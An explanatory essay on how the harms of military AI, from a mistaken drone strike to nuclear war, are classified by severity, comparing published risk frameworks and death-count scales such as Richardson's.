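# Grading the harms of military AI: levels of severity and the question of a single scale

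## Military AI, harm, risk and what a level is

Military AI is the use of artificial intelligence in the systems and operations of armed forces. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, gives a broad list of uses in its *Frequently asked questions*: autonomous weapons, decision support, cyber operations, logistics, surveillance and intelligence analysis. The harms people worry about range from the death of a farmer because software misidentified his truck as military to nuclear war or human extinction. Several analysts have published classifications of these harms by severity or by kind.

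The debate over autonomous weapons began with law and the treatment of individual people. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, trace it to the early 2000s, when some scholars defended such weapons and others called for a ban. It grew after 2012, when the US Department of Defense issued a directive on autonomous weapons and the campaign group Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, its case against "killer robots". Critics objected that machines could not tell soldiers from civilians reliably enough, and that letting a machine decide to kill someone violates that person's dignity, however well the machine performs. Some also worried about stability, since leaders might go to war more readily if they no longer had to win over reluctant soldiers or voters. ICRC (2021) named "dangers of conflict escalation" alongside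 harm to civilians and combatants.

Diplomats focused on autonomous weapons for years. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025), a study from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes how the discussion widened, up to a General Assembly resolution of December 2024 that was the first on military AI as a whole. The study lists miscalculation and unintended escalation among the dangers. In their work on military AI, researchers who study global catastrophes have looked mostly at autonomous weapons and nuclear weapons, according to *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023). Treaty talks still concern only autonomous weapons. In November 2026, states gave themselves two years to draft an instrument but did not commit to making it binding, according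 to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

### Four kinds of system

A remotely piloted weapon need not contain any AI. Its human crew watch through its cameras and choose each target. On 29 August 2021, the crew of an American Reaper drone fired on a car in Kabul that US forces wrongly believed was carrying a bomb. The driver was an aid worker, and the strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. People made that mistake, so when a similar death is blamed on AI, the fair comparison is with what human crews do.

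AI decision support is software that proposes targets or courses of action to people, who formally decide. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) gives the Israeli system Lavender as an example. Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. According to these interviews, it combines signs such as calling patterns, social media connections and frequent changes of address into a risk score for each person, then ranks people and flags those at the top for possible lethal action. A companion system, Gospel, does similar work for buildings and infrastructure. Israel maintains that a human operator must approve every strike. Wood and colleagues doubt that this approval is a sufficient safeguard, because the way a recommendation appears on a screen can predispose a person to accept it.

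An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets from sensor data without further human action, so its user does not know exactly what it will strike, or when, or where. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), sensors measure heat, shape, speed or a radar signal, and the weapon fires when the readings match a "target profile", a general description of a type of target. The Israeli Harpy, which homes in on radar emissions, works this way, as do the close-in guns that warships use against incoming missiles. Neither requires AI in the modern sense of software that learns from data. The ICRC says that most autonomous weapons today attack missiles, radars or warships in places without civilians, and that a human operator supervises nearly all of them and can intervene.

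The boundaries of this definition are disputed. The ICRC counts landmines as crude autonomous weapons because a mine selects its victim by sensor after someone lays it. Taddeo and Blanchard exclude them because a mine merely reacts to a trigger and pursues no goal. The choice matters for grading harms, because autonomous weapons have a long record of civilian casualties if mines are included, but a short and hard-to-interpret one if they are not. Taddeo and Blanchard found twelve official definitions. Britain's required a system "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", a bar so high that a government could renounce autonomous weapons and still build weapons with increasing autonomy.

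Drones that change mode in flight are even harder to classify. Ukrainian firms sell modules that steer a drone to its target after Russian jamming cuts the pilot's link. If the pilot had already picked the target, the ICRC would not call the drone autonomous, because locking on to a chosen object is a different function from choosing it. That reasoning does not cover a drone that finds a new target after losing its link. The United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons provisionally agreed, in its *Rolling text* (2025), to describe them as systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. When the group finished its work in September 2026, its chair told delegates that the test is what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. By that test, a drone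 with a target-finding backup mode fits the description even if a pilot flies it nearly all the time.

AI in nuclear command covers software that helps to detect an attack, pass on orders, plan a response or advise leaders on how to respond. Militaries have discussed the idea since the Cold War, as Maas and colleagues note, but they publish little about the systems they run. The best-known example is older than modern AI. In September 1983 the Soviet Union's automated satellite warning system reported the launch of five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm false. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight on high cloud as rocket exhaust.

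### Three rules from the laws of war

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies to all of these systems. Three of its rules come up in nearly every argument about them. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at the former. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the concrete military advantage anticipated. Precaution requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take feasible steps to spare civilians, such as checking the target, and to cancel the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

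The status of a target can change quickly. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to carrying passengers. An army may lawfully attack the bus while it carries soldiers but not afterwards, though its shape and heat stay the same. Soldiers also gain protection when they surrender or lie wounded, so the law covers some harm to combatants as well as harm to civilians. For this reason, the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which weapons that select people by sensor would not carry a significant risk of violations.

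A commander using an ordinary weapon applies the rules to a known target at a known time. The ICRC argues that a commander using an autonomous weapon must judge in advance every strike it might make, over the whole area and for as long as it stays active. This is manageable for a gun that guards a ship in open sea for ten minutes, but looks close to impossible for a weapon that roams a town all afternoon. Swarms, groups of drones that coordinate among themselves, make it harder because the group can behave in ways that nobody programmed, and its user can at best predict its actions as probabilities. The expert group's *Rolling text* would prohibit the use of any autonomous weapon whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires.

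These rules have two limits that matter for grading harm. First, a death can be terrible without being unlawful, since an attacker who took every feasible precaution may still make an honest mistake. Second, the rules apply to attacks and include no test for whether a weapon makes war more likely, which may be part of why a debate led by lawyers took so long to turn to the subject of nuclear escalation.

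### Harm, risk and levels

Harm is damage to people or to things they value. Humanitarian harm means death, injury, fear, displacement or violations of the laws of war suffered by people in a conflict. A hazard is something that could cause harm, whether or not it ever does, so a drone with a poor target recogniser is a hazard even in storage.

Severity is how bad an outcome would be, likelihood is how probable it is, and risk combines the two, most simply by multiplying them. Suppose the chance of a war that would kill 100 million people is one in 10,000 each year. The expected toll is then 10,000 deaths a year, the same as from 10,000 mistaken strikes a year that each kill one person. The two risks are equal by this measure, but hardly anyone would treat them as the same problem, because the strikes would kill people every day, while in almost every year the war would not happen.

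They also differ in what specialists call strength of knowledge, meaning the quality of the data, models and expert agreement behind a probability. Investigators can count mistaken strikes, with effort. The one-in-10,000 probability of the war would rest on models and judgement, and two careful people might disagree about it by a factor of a hundred.

Strategic risk is the chance that military AI makes war between states, or its escalation, more likely or more destructive. A global catastrophe is mass death across several world regions, but the threshold varies by author. Maas and colleagues require at least one million deaths across at least several regions, within a period of minutes to several years. They contrast this with an influential earlier proposal by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who thought that 10,000 deaths might not be enough and that 10 million deaths, or 10 trillion dollars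 of economic loss, would qualify. A war that killed two million people in one country would meet Maas and colleagues' death threshold but not their geographic requirement.

Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A war could kill a billion people and still not be existential if the survivors recovered. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might be existential with far fewer deaths. Maas and colleagues observe that researchers have not agreed on where global catastrophe ends and existential risk begins.

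A level is a band in a ranking of harms by severity, and somebody has to choose where each band starts. Most such rankings are ordinal scales, which means they show which harm is worse but not by how much, just as finishing places in a race don't show the gaps between runners. Level four is therefore not necessarily twice as bad as level two. A high level of severity also doesn't mean a high risk, because the ranking leaves out likelihood.

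### Three cases

Three cases, all invented, make the differences easier to hold on to.

In the drone case, an attack drone loses its radio link near a front line and switches to its own target recognition. The software classifies a farmer's pickup as a military vehicle, and the drone strikes it. The strike kills one man, whom nobody had meant to kill or chosen as a target.

In the swarm case, an armed force releases thousands of small drones over a city, each able to find and attack people. Several thousand residents die in an afternoon. The drones work as intended. The attack breaks the rule of distinction as plainly as a massacre with rifles would, but it takes far fewer attackers.

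In the false-warning case, software in a nuclear-armed state's early-warning network misclassifies harmless sensor data as a missile attack. The state's leaders have minutes to decide. They believe the report and launch, the other side retaliates, and tens of millions of people die in the first day. The software misleads the leaders but fires no weapons itself, and the deaths are caused by nuclear weapons, which have existed since the 1940s.

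### What "continuum" could mean

People who call these harms a continuum may be making any of three claims.

They may mean that every harm in the classification can be ranked by a single quantity. The obvious candidate is the number of deaths, which rises across the cases from one to several thousand to tens of millions. A good measure would also have to account for other differences between the cases, such as the terror of people who live under drones, the intention behind the swarm attack, or the loss of future generations if a war left no survivors. This is a question about how the harms compare, and it would make sense even if no event of one kind had any effect on the others.

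Or they may mean scaling up, where an army reaches the next level of harm by using more of the same weapon. If one drone kills a farmer, the question is how much harm ten thousand or ten million would do, and whether anyone could build, launch and direct that many. The false-warning case involves no attack drones, so anyone who claims that scaling up leads to that level must show that drones alone could reach a comparable toll.

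The remaining claim is about a causal pathway, a chain of events by which military AI, or harm at one level, raises the chance of harm at a higher one. If the pickup in the drone case was carrying a military adviser from a nuclear-armed ally, the ally might put its forces on alert. If its warning network falsely reported a launch a week later, officers who would have dismissed the report on a quiet day might take it seriously. The probability of the whole chain is the product of the probabilities of its steps. To use made-up numbers, if one such strike in ten leads to an alert, one alert in ten coincides with a false warning, and leaders act on one of those warnings in a hundred, then one strike in 10,000 ends in nuclear war. A real argument has to show that the strike adds to the danger, since false warnings can also arrive without a strike.

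Two harms can be measured on a single scale even if the lesser one neither scales up to the greater nor leads to it. A child who trips on a kerb and bruises a knee can be ranked on the same scale of injury as a roofer who falls from a scaffold and dies. But the child's bruise did not contribute to the roofer's death, and a thousand bruised knees do not add up to one death. When lesser and greater harms share a cause, it is also easy to mistake the lesser for a cause of the greater. An old man who stumbles every week may be more likely than his neighbour to die of a fall, but poor balance could explain both the stumbles and the death. Similarly, a tense and badly run war could produce many mistaken drone strikes and a nuclear crisis without the strikes having caused the crisis.

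An act that kills few people can also lead to far greater harm. In June 1914 an assassin in Sarajevo killed two people, and the crisis that followed led to the First World War, which killed millions. Historians still argue about how much the murders contributed, but the war was a different kind of harm from the assassinations as well as a larger one.

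## Existing classifications, by severity and by kind

Some published classifications rank harms by severity, while others sort them by kind without ranking them. Most were designed for a practical purpose, such as helping a ministry decide what to worry about first or helping diplomats choose which weapons to restrict, and that purpose affects which harms they include. *A Risk Framework for AI-Enabled Military Systems* (2024), written for the international law blog Opinio Juris by someone who spent thirty-six years in the military, proposes five tiers of risk meant to balance speculative dangers against immediate ones. Most schemes cover a narrower range.

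### Ratings of impact

In March 2024, Britain's defence and foreign ministries asked RAND Europe, the European arm of a non-profit research institute, to survey the strategic risks and opportunities of military AI. For *Strategic competition in the age of AI*, Black, Eken and colleagues (2024) spent one month reviewing about 200 publications, interviewing 54 officials and specialists, and picking ten issues for urgent attention.

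They then rated the possible impact of each issue. An issue rated "significant" could put a country at a disadvantage in hostile activity short of war. One rated "severe" could do so in a conventional war, and one rated "catastrophic" could lead to catastrophe or an existential threat. The definitions don't specify numbers of deaths.

Three of the ten issues arise within a country: economic disruption and economic warfare, information manipulation such as deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio), and changes in the productivity, size and lethality of armed forces. Six are international. AI could erode the rules-based international order, help governments repress their people, empower non-state groups (for instance by helping them make biological weapons), shift the balance between attack and defence, change how conflicts escalate, and affect nuclear deterrence. The remaining issue is artificial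 general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks), whose goals might differ from those its makers intended.

Black and colleagues expect the largest effects from information manipulation, stronger non-state groups, linked changes in attack, escalation and nuclear deterrence, and artificial general intelligence. They include deepfakes partly because these could distort military decisions during a crisis, so a problem that sounds domestic could also raise the risk of war.

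Two of the three ratings, significant and severe, refer to a country's disadvantage against its rivals, while the third, catastrophic, refers to the size of a disaster. A government tricked by a forged video into giving up a province could lose a war without anyone being killed, and this would count as severe. If the massacre in the swarm case happened in a country where Britain had no stake, it would put Britain at no disadvantage, so it would have no rating unless somebody decided that several thousand deaths make a catastrophe.

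The ten issues do not include the mistaken killing of civilians. The ministries had asked about the strategic level because much of the existing research dealt with the tactical level, so the omission probably reflects their request more than a view that such deaths matter less. Still, the scheme is not a complete ranking of the harms of military AI.

Black and colleagues use the word "continuum" for relations between states, which run from alliances through hostile acts short of war to conventional and nuclear war. Their ratings partly follow this order, which is based on the intensity of conflict. A more intense conflict does not always do more harm, since a conventional war that lasts for years can kill far more people than one nuclear weapon fired at a ship in mid-ocean.

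The ratings also deliberately leave out likelihood. Black and colleagues distinguish methods for well-understood dangers, where analysts can multiply probability by impact, from methods for deep uncertainty, where they look for policies that minimise regret across many plausible futures. Regret means how much worse a policy turns out than the best alternative would have. For example, a hotline between two nuclear commands wastes a little money if the danger was overrated but could save millions of lives if it was not. Because so little is known about the effects of military AI, the team preferred the second approach for now and gave no probabilities.

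The team drew its list of ten from prominent themes in the interviews and publications, so the list also shows what specialists worry about. Agreement among specialists is some evidence, though it is weaker if they have all read the same papers. Biometric Update's *RAND warns of hostile use of AI deepfakes, risks to privacy, democracy* quotes the team as calling the dispute between people who worry about existential risk and people who worry about present harms a "false dichotomy". The team's reason is that major governments and technology firms have the resources to address both. That supports funding work on both but doesn't settle how to compare them.

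The lead researcher has since described the same field without ratings. Black (2026), in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, argues that greater lethality, a changed balance between attack and defence, faster proliferation and stronger non-state groups could each make relations between states less stable. These are claims about causal pathways. If a shift towards attack makes war more likely, the change in probability is its most important effect, and a rating of impact alone leaves that out.

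### A matrix of severity and likelihood

In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues do include likelihood in their classification. They want states to have a shared method for deciding which autonomous weapons to prohibit, which to allow under conditions and which to allow freely. They do not cover decision-support or nuclear warning software.

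They start from a framework that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, uses for climate risks. The size of a risk depends on the hazard, who or what is exposed to it, how vulnerable they are, and what measures exist to limit the damage. In the drone case, the hazard is a target recogniser that mistakes a pickup for a military vehicle. The farmer is exposed because he drives near the front, and vulnerable because he knows nothing about the drone and cannot signal to it. A limit on where the drone may attack after losing its link would be a protective measure. The factors can also trigger one another, as when one malfunction leads to several unintended attacks.

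An assessor uses all this to choose one of five severity levels and one of five likelihood bands, then reads the rating off a table. The paper's preprint gives the following table.

| Severity | Likelihood 0–0.20 | 0.20–0.40 | 0.40–0.60 | 0.60–0.80 | 0.80–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Low | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Serious | Negligible | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Moderate | Negligible | Low | High | High | High |
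| Light | Negligible | Negligible | Low | High | High |
| Minimal | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible |

The preprint marks the likelihood axis with a percent sign, but its text defines 0 as impossible and 1 as certain, so 0.20 must mean a 20% chance. Ratings rise towards the top right, where harms are severe and likely. This order is probably reasonable for most pairs of ordinary battlefield risks.

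It fails for rare disasters. Compare a 0.1% chance of a war that kills a billion people with a 90% chance of strikes that kill a hundred. Blanchard and colleagues attach no death tolls to their levels, so suppose that a billion deaths are major and a hundred are moderate. The war then rates low and the strikes rate high. The expected deaths are:

- for the war, 0.001 × 1,000,000,000 = 1,000,000
- for the strikes, 0.9 × 100 = 90

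The danger with the lower rating has an expected toll about 11,000 times as large. Classing the hundred deaths as light instead of moderate makes no difference, because a nearly certain light harm also rates high. The order would be correct only if a hundred deaths counted as minimal, which nobody drafting rules to protect civilians is likely to accept.

The main problem is the lowest band of likelihood, which covers everything from almost zero to one in five. A one-in-a-billion chance of nuclear war and a one-in-six chance are both rated low. A 0.1% annual chance would take about 223 years to accumulate to 20% and raise the rating. The row for serious harm is odder, because the rating jumps from negligible at a likelihood of 19% to high at 21%, skipping low.

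Louis Anthony Cox, a risk analyst whom Blanchard and colleagues cite, argued in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that the coarse bands of a risk matrix can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes and can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. He argued that these errors are worst when the more severe harms are also the less frequent ones, and that a matrix can then do worse than ranking the risks at random. The harms of military AI seem to fit this pattern. Mistaken strikes happen in every war and mostly kill a few people each, while a full nuclear war could kill a large part of humanity and has never happened.

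Blanchard and colleagues did, however, build their matrix to judge a particular weapon in a particular setting. Nobody would field a gun with a one-in-six chance of firing on its own side, so a regulator might rarely need to tell small probabilities apart. They also count more than deaths as harm, including damage to power stations, groundwater, data systems and legal principles, and the fear that drones cause among people who live under them. A count of expected deaths therefore measures only part of what they wanted to grade.

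Even for a single weapon, though, the rating depends on the period or number of uses to which the likelihood refers, which the table does not specify. Suppose the drone in the drone case has a 1% chance per flight of striking a civilian vehicle and killing one person, and that one such death is a moderate harm. For one flight, the rating is negligible. Over a hundred flights, the chance of at least one such strike is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and the rating is high. A manufacturer could truthfully report the 1% figure while a humanitarian group truthfully reported the 63% figure.

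Blanchard and colleagues present the matrix as a first version and suggest several improvements, including fuzzy sets, in which a value can belong partly to two neighbouring categories. A likelihood of 19% would then fall partly in the next band up, smoothing the jump at 20%. But 0.1% is well inside the lowest band, so the billion-death war would still rank below the strikes.

Another remedy is to drop the bands and plot likelihood and consequence on continuous scales, with a margin of uncertainty around each point. This would put the two dangers in the right order if someone can state their severity as a number. Analysts often use words like "major" because they can't give a number, or because they disagree about what to count. Blanchard and colleagues accept that continuous scales would not remove ambiguity about consequences.

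They put more weight on the strength of knowledge behind a probability. In their example, a mistaken-targeting risk in the lowest band, estimated from weak evidence, could count as equal to a hacking risk in the next band up, estimated from strong evidence. If an assessor moved the billion-death war one column to the right for the same reason, its rating would rise from low to high, the same as the rating for the hundred deaths. That is better than rating the war lower, but equal ratings are still hard to defend when the expected tolls are so far apart.

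The rating is not yet a decision, because communities differ in how much risk they will accept. To make that judgement explicit, Blanchard and colleagues borrow a formula from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

W = (Iₓ × Wₓ) / (Cᵧ × Wᵧ)

Here Iₓ is how badly the weapon interferes with a principle, such as distinction, and Cᵧ is how important the competing interest is in the situation, such as deterring an invasion. Wₓ and Wᵧ are the general weights the community gives to the principle and the interest. A high result favours protecting the principle, and a low one favours accepting the weapon.

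Blanchard and colleagues decline to put in numbers, since states have no agreed values and any choice could look arbitrary. As an invented example, suppose the two general weights are equal and the interference is 4. A state at peace might give the weapon's military benefit a 2, for a result of 2, while a state that fears invasion might give it a 16, for a result of 0.25. The two states could agree on every cell of the matrix and still reach opposite conclusions about the same drone. Blanchard and colleagues also warn that subjective estimates could lead different authorities, or one authority in different years, to rate comparable weapons differently.

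### Where a global catastrophe begins

Researchers who study global catastrophes have tried to set numerical thresholds for the upper part of the severity range. Maas and colleagues set theirs at one million deaths, which falls within the gap that Bostrom and Ćirković left open between 10,000 and 10 million deaths.

Whether an event counts as a global catastrophe can depend on the threshold chosen. Suppose that in the false-warning case the leaders realise their mistake after the first few missiles, and three million people die in cities in North America, Europe and East Asia. This is a global catastrophe by Maas and colleagues' definition. Its status is unsettled by Bostrom and Ćirković's death toll, although the destruction might still qualify if it cost 10 trillion dollars. Raising the threshold to 10 million deaths would exclude the event, even though the same number of people had died.

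The two definitions can also differ in the opposite direction. If the war is between two neighbouring states and kills 20 million people, all in one region, it meets Bostrom and Ćirković's criterion for deaths but not Maas and colleagues' criterion for geography.

Maas and colleagues' time limit of several years can also affect how a harm is classified. If autonomous weapons killed 100,000 people a year in long wars on several continents, the death toll would reach one million after a decade. It is unclear whether a decade counts as "several years", but the death toll would be the same either way.

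The swarm case, with several thousand deaths in one city, is not a global catastrophe under any of these definitions. If each attack killed 5,000 people, it would take 200 attacks spread over several regions to reach one million deaths, and 2,000 to reach ten million. The number of attacks needed for a global catastrophe therefore varies tenfold with the definition, regardless of whether an army could carry them out.

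### Sorting by kind

The United Nations' disarmament research institute separates risks of the technology from risks to global security. The first group covers systems that fail, that an enemy can hack or that mislead the people using them. The second covers dangers such as miscalculation, escalation and the spread of weapons. The division has more to do with cause and effect than with the size of the harm. In the false-warning case, a fault in the technology produces a disaster for global security, so the same event belongs in both groups.

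AI could also cause a global security disaster without malfunctioning. The Global Challenges Foundation (2025), which publishes reports on catastrophic risks, lists several ways in which AI could weaken nuclear stability. Two of these, false alarms in early-warning systems and openings for cyberattack in command and control, are weaknesses in the technology. But the foundation also lists weaker confidence in second-strike forces, the weapons with which a state could retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Software that found hidden missile submarines perfectly would weaken that confidence more than software that found them badly, so fixing the software's bugs could make this danger worse.

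*Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Morgan, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2020) sorts risks into ethical, operational and strategic. The researchers finished their work for the US Air Force in September 2018 and warn that the report does not describe the state of the subject in 2020, though their categories have dated less than a list of weapons would have.

The "ethical" heading covers reasons why something is wrong, "operational" covers what happens when forces use a system, and "strategic" covers effects on war and peace between states. Because these are different questions, one weapon can raise all three concerns, or do well on one and badly on another. Morgan and colleagues surveyed Americans on whether autonomous weapons violate human dignity, whether they would be more precise than people, and whether they would make war more likely. Someone could answer yes to all three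 without contradiction. Greater precision would ease the operational concern, but it could deepen the strategic one if leaders thought a precise war would bring few losses.

Classifications by kind are hard to convert into a single scale. If a new targeting system halves mistaken strikes but makes its owner somewhat readier to attack a neighbour, a classification by kind can record one improvement and one deterioration. A single scale has to combine the two, which requires deciding how many civilian deaths are as bad as a given increase in the chance of war. Morgan and colleagues also counted how often each risk came up in interviews with 24 experts, but such counts can't provide that comparison, because people may mention a risk often merely because it is in the news.

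The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangers from advanced technology, divides autonomous weapons into those that attack people and those that attack objects, as warships' anti-missile guns do. Weapons that attack people raise the hardest questions about telling combatants from civilians and are the obvious tool for a massacre, while those that attack objects often work far from civilians.

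Weapons that target people seem to pose a greater risk of humanitarian harm than weapons that target objects, but they may well pose less strategic risk. For example, an autonomous vessel that sinks a rival's warship in peacetime might harm no civilians, but the sinking could start a war between nuclear powers.

Harms can also be classified by type of system. Wood and colleagues, in the 2026 paper that describes Lavender, argue that critics and defenders of military "AI" lump together technologies with little in common, and that an objection to one type does not automatically apply to another. The objection that a machine decides who dies is strong against an autonomous weapon. With Lavender, a person formally approves each strike, so the worry is that the approval may be too hasty to mean much. Neither objection fits early-warning software, which does not select people to kill but is dangerous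 because leaders have only minutes to decide whether to believe its warnings.

This is right about moral and legal objections, but less so about technical ones. A classifier that meets data unlike anything in its training may go wrong whether it is identifying pickup trucks or missile plumes. Evidence of that weakness in one system is a reason to test for it in the other, even though the consequences and remedies differ. The sensible rule is to ask what an objection depends on. An objection that depends on the absence of a human doesn't apply to systems that have one, but an objection based on how the software learns may apply much more widely.

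### The three cases compared

The table below places the three recurring cases in each scheme. The cases are invented, so the placements are based on the schemes' definitions and are open to argument.

| Basis of the scheme | Drone case | Swarm case | False-warning case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disadvantage to a country, or catastrophe | No clear rating | Severe if it affects the course of a war; catastrophic if several thousand deaths suffice | Catastrophic |
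| Severity and likelihood | Negligible for one flight, high for a hundred | Negligible or low if less than 20% likely | Outside the scheme; low if included and less than 20% likely |
| Global catastrophe | No | No | Yes by number of deaths; by geography, only if they span several regions |
| Technology or global security | Technology | Neither fits well | Both |
| Ethical, operational or strategic | Operational and ethical | Mainly ethical | Operational and strategic |
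| Type of target | Object | People | None |
| Type of system | Autonomous weapon | Autonomous weapon | AI in nuclear command |

The classifications differ most on the swarm case. If an assessor rates this plan to murder several thousand people as serious in severity and 15% likely over some period, its matrix rating is negligible. The same attack could count as catastrophic under the RAND Europe definitions, because they set no minimum toll. It also fits poorly into the split between technology and global security, because the drones do what their owners want and one massacre need not draw in any other state.

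In the drone case, a man dies, yet the target-based scheme classifies the case under objects because the software was searching for a vehicle. A rule against autonomous weapons that target people would not have saved him unless it also covered weapons that attack vehicles with people inside.

Which cases look most alike also depends on the scheme. Sorting by type of system groups the drone with the swarm and separates the early-warning network. Sorting by number of deaths separates the single killing from the two mass killings, though their death tolls also differ enormously. Sorting by type of fault groups the drone with the early-warning network, since in both cases software misreads harmless data as a threat. Better recognition software could have saved the farmer and prevented the nuclear war, but in the swarm case it would only help the attackers find more people.

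## Whether deaths can serve as one measure for every level

Investigators can count deaths, add them up and multiply them by a probability, but they can do much less with most of the labels in the published classifications.

### What different scales permit

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales of measurement by the arithmetic they allow. Three of his types cover nearly every scale used in the debate about military AI.

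A nominal scale only sorts things into groups, such as "attacks people" and "attacks objects". An analyst can count the weapons in each group, but neither group ranks above the other.

An ordinal scale ranks outcomes, as the severity levels in a risk matrix do. Its numbers can't be meaningfully averaged, though people often average them anyway. Suppose weapon A has two equally likely outcomes, one at level 1 and one at level 5, while both of weapon B's outcomes are at level 4. A averages 3 and B averages 4, so B looks worse. But the numbers only show the order of the levels, so an analyst could have numbered them 1, 2, 3, 10 and 100 instead. Then A averages 50.5 and B averages 10, so A looks worse.

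A ratio scale has equal units and a true zero, so 200 is twice 100 and zero means none. Death counts form such a scale, which is why it makes sense to talk about an expected toll. But using them to grade harm also requires the disputed claim that badness is proportional to the toll, so that twice as many deaths are twice as bad and two harms with equal tolls are equally bad.

### Every deadly quarrel on one scale

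Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and pacifist, used deaths to compare quarrels ranging from single murders to the world wars. American Scientist's *Statistics of Deadly Quarrels* (2002) describes his catalogue of killings from about 1820 to 1950. He gave each quarrel a magnitude, the base-10 logarithm of its number of deaths, so each step up the scale means ten times as many deaths.

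| Deaths | Magnitude | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | The farmer in the drone case |
| 100 | 2 | A terror campaign |
| 100,000 | 5 | Slightly more than the average war between states since 1946, in battle deaths |
| 1,000,000 | 6 | The threshold Maas and colleagues set for a global catastrophe |
| 8,000,000,000 | 9.9 | Roughly everyone alive |

Richardson chose logarithms largely because historians seldom know death tolls precisely but can usually estimate the logarithm to within 0.5. A war of magnitude 6, give or take 0.5, killed between about 316,000 and 3.16 million people. Magnitudes can't be added directly, so anyone who wants a total has to convert them back to deaths first. Two wars of magnitude 6 kill two million people in total, which is magnitude 6.3.

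There are good reasons to put everything on this scale. Richardson had a moral reason for including murder, which was that one large group of people may condemn a killing as murder while another praises it as legitimate war. He gave Ireland in 1921 and Palestine in his own day as examples. A count of deaths doesn't depend on which group the analyst belongs to. It also gives the farmer the same weight as any one person who dies in a nuclear war, which is hard to object to.

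Counting deaths can also correct people's impressions. In Richardson's data, the two world wars caused about 36 million deaths, or about 60% of the total. The next largest share, 9.7 million, came from quarrels that killed one to three people each. All the other wars, riots and raids together accounted for less than a quarter. Someone judging by history books would probably have guessed that the smaller wars mattered far more than murders.

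Governments have to compare harms at different levels anyway. A ministry that spends its money on checking drone software rather than on nuclear hotlines has implicitly compared the harms each is meant to prevent. If it had used expected deaths to do so, a critic could at least check the calculation.

Using deaths as the measure still requires deciding which deaths to count. Richardson left out accidents and negligence, so a strict reading might exclude the farmer, whom nobody meant to kill. He also left out deaths from famine and disease, which would exclude anyone who starved after a nuclear exchange. Researchers today often count only battle deaths, meaning military ones, because the figures are more reliable. That count would exclude both the farmer and the several thousand residents killed in the swarm case. A wider definition would include these deaths, but the figures would be less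 reliable.

### What the sizes of wars show

Richardson also noticed that quarrels become rarer in a regular way as they become larger. Aaron Clauset tested this with modern statistics in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), using 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The wars ranged from 1,000 battle deaths, the minimum for inclusion, to 16.6 million in the Second World War. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), he compared his results with Richardson's original claims.

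The sizes of the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths fitted a power law, in which the probability of a war with x deaths is proportional to x^−1.53. The chance that a war exceeds a given size then falls as x^−0.53, so wars ten times as deadly are only about 3.4 times as rare. Of a hundred wars with more than 10,000 battle deaths, about thirty would be expected to pass 100,000, nine to pass a million and two or three to pass ten million. Clauset found no sign that the chance of a very large war had changed since 1823. If it hasn't, the chance of another war at least as deadly as the Second World War is about 43% per century.

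*Explaining conflict violence in terms of conflict actor dynamics*, a study of the armed conflict in Colombia, found that the sizes of violent events followed a power law. It inferred that large and small events come from the same process, so one theory might explain both. If the same held for military AI, a mistaken drone strike and a nuclear war would be small and large outcomes of the same process, and studying such strikes could help us understand nuclear war.

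A smooth curve is weak evidence for that, partly because a mixture of quite different things can produce one. Word frequencies in text, for example, follow a power law called Zipf's law, in which a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank from most to least common. In *Zipf's law arises naturally in structured, high-dimensional data*, Aitchison, Corradi and Latham (2014) found that the law disappears when words are split by part of speech. Nouns are numerous and individually rare, while words like "the" and "this" are few and very common, and the law appears only when all the groups are pooled. Murders, riots and invasions could likewise fall on a smooth curve without sharing a cause.

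Another reason is that many unrelated processes produce the same curve. Frank (2009), in *The Common Patterns of Nature*, argues that finding a pattern that can arise in many ways shows only that one of those ways produced it. With wars, even the shape of the curve is uncertain. González-Val (2015), in *War size distribution*, found that a different curve, the log-normal, is also plausible, and that random growth of conflicts could generate either one.

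Richardson's data are also thinnest for the riots and raids between murder and war, where a link between the two would have to appear. He took murders from crime reports and wars from histories. For the events in between, he relied on interpolation and other estimates, which he admitted were weak, so some of the smoothness there came from his own method. The archived data set, Richardson's *Statistics of Deadly Quarrels, 1809-1949*, covers magnitudes from 2.5 to 7.5, or roughly 300 to 30 million deaths. The drone case is far below that range and human extinction is far above it.

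Even within the range, the curve bends away from the power law below 7,061 battle deaths, which Clauset takes as a hint that smaller wars may arise differently. He left out civil wars because they have different causes and relatively few of them become very large.

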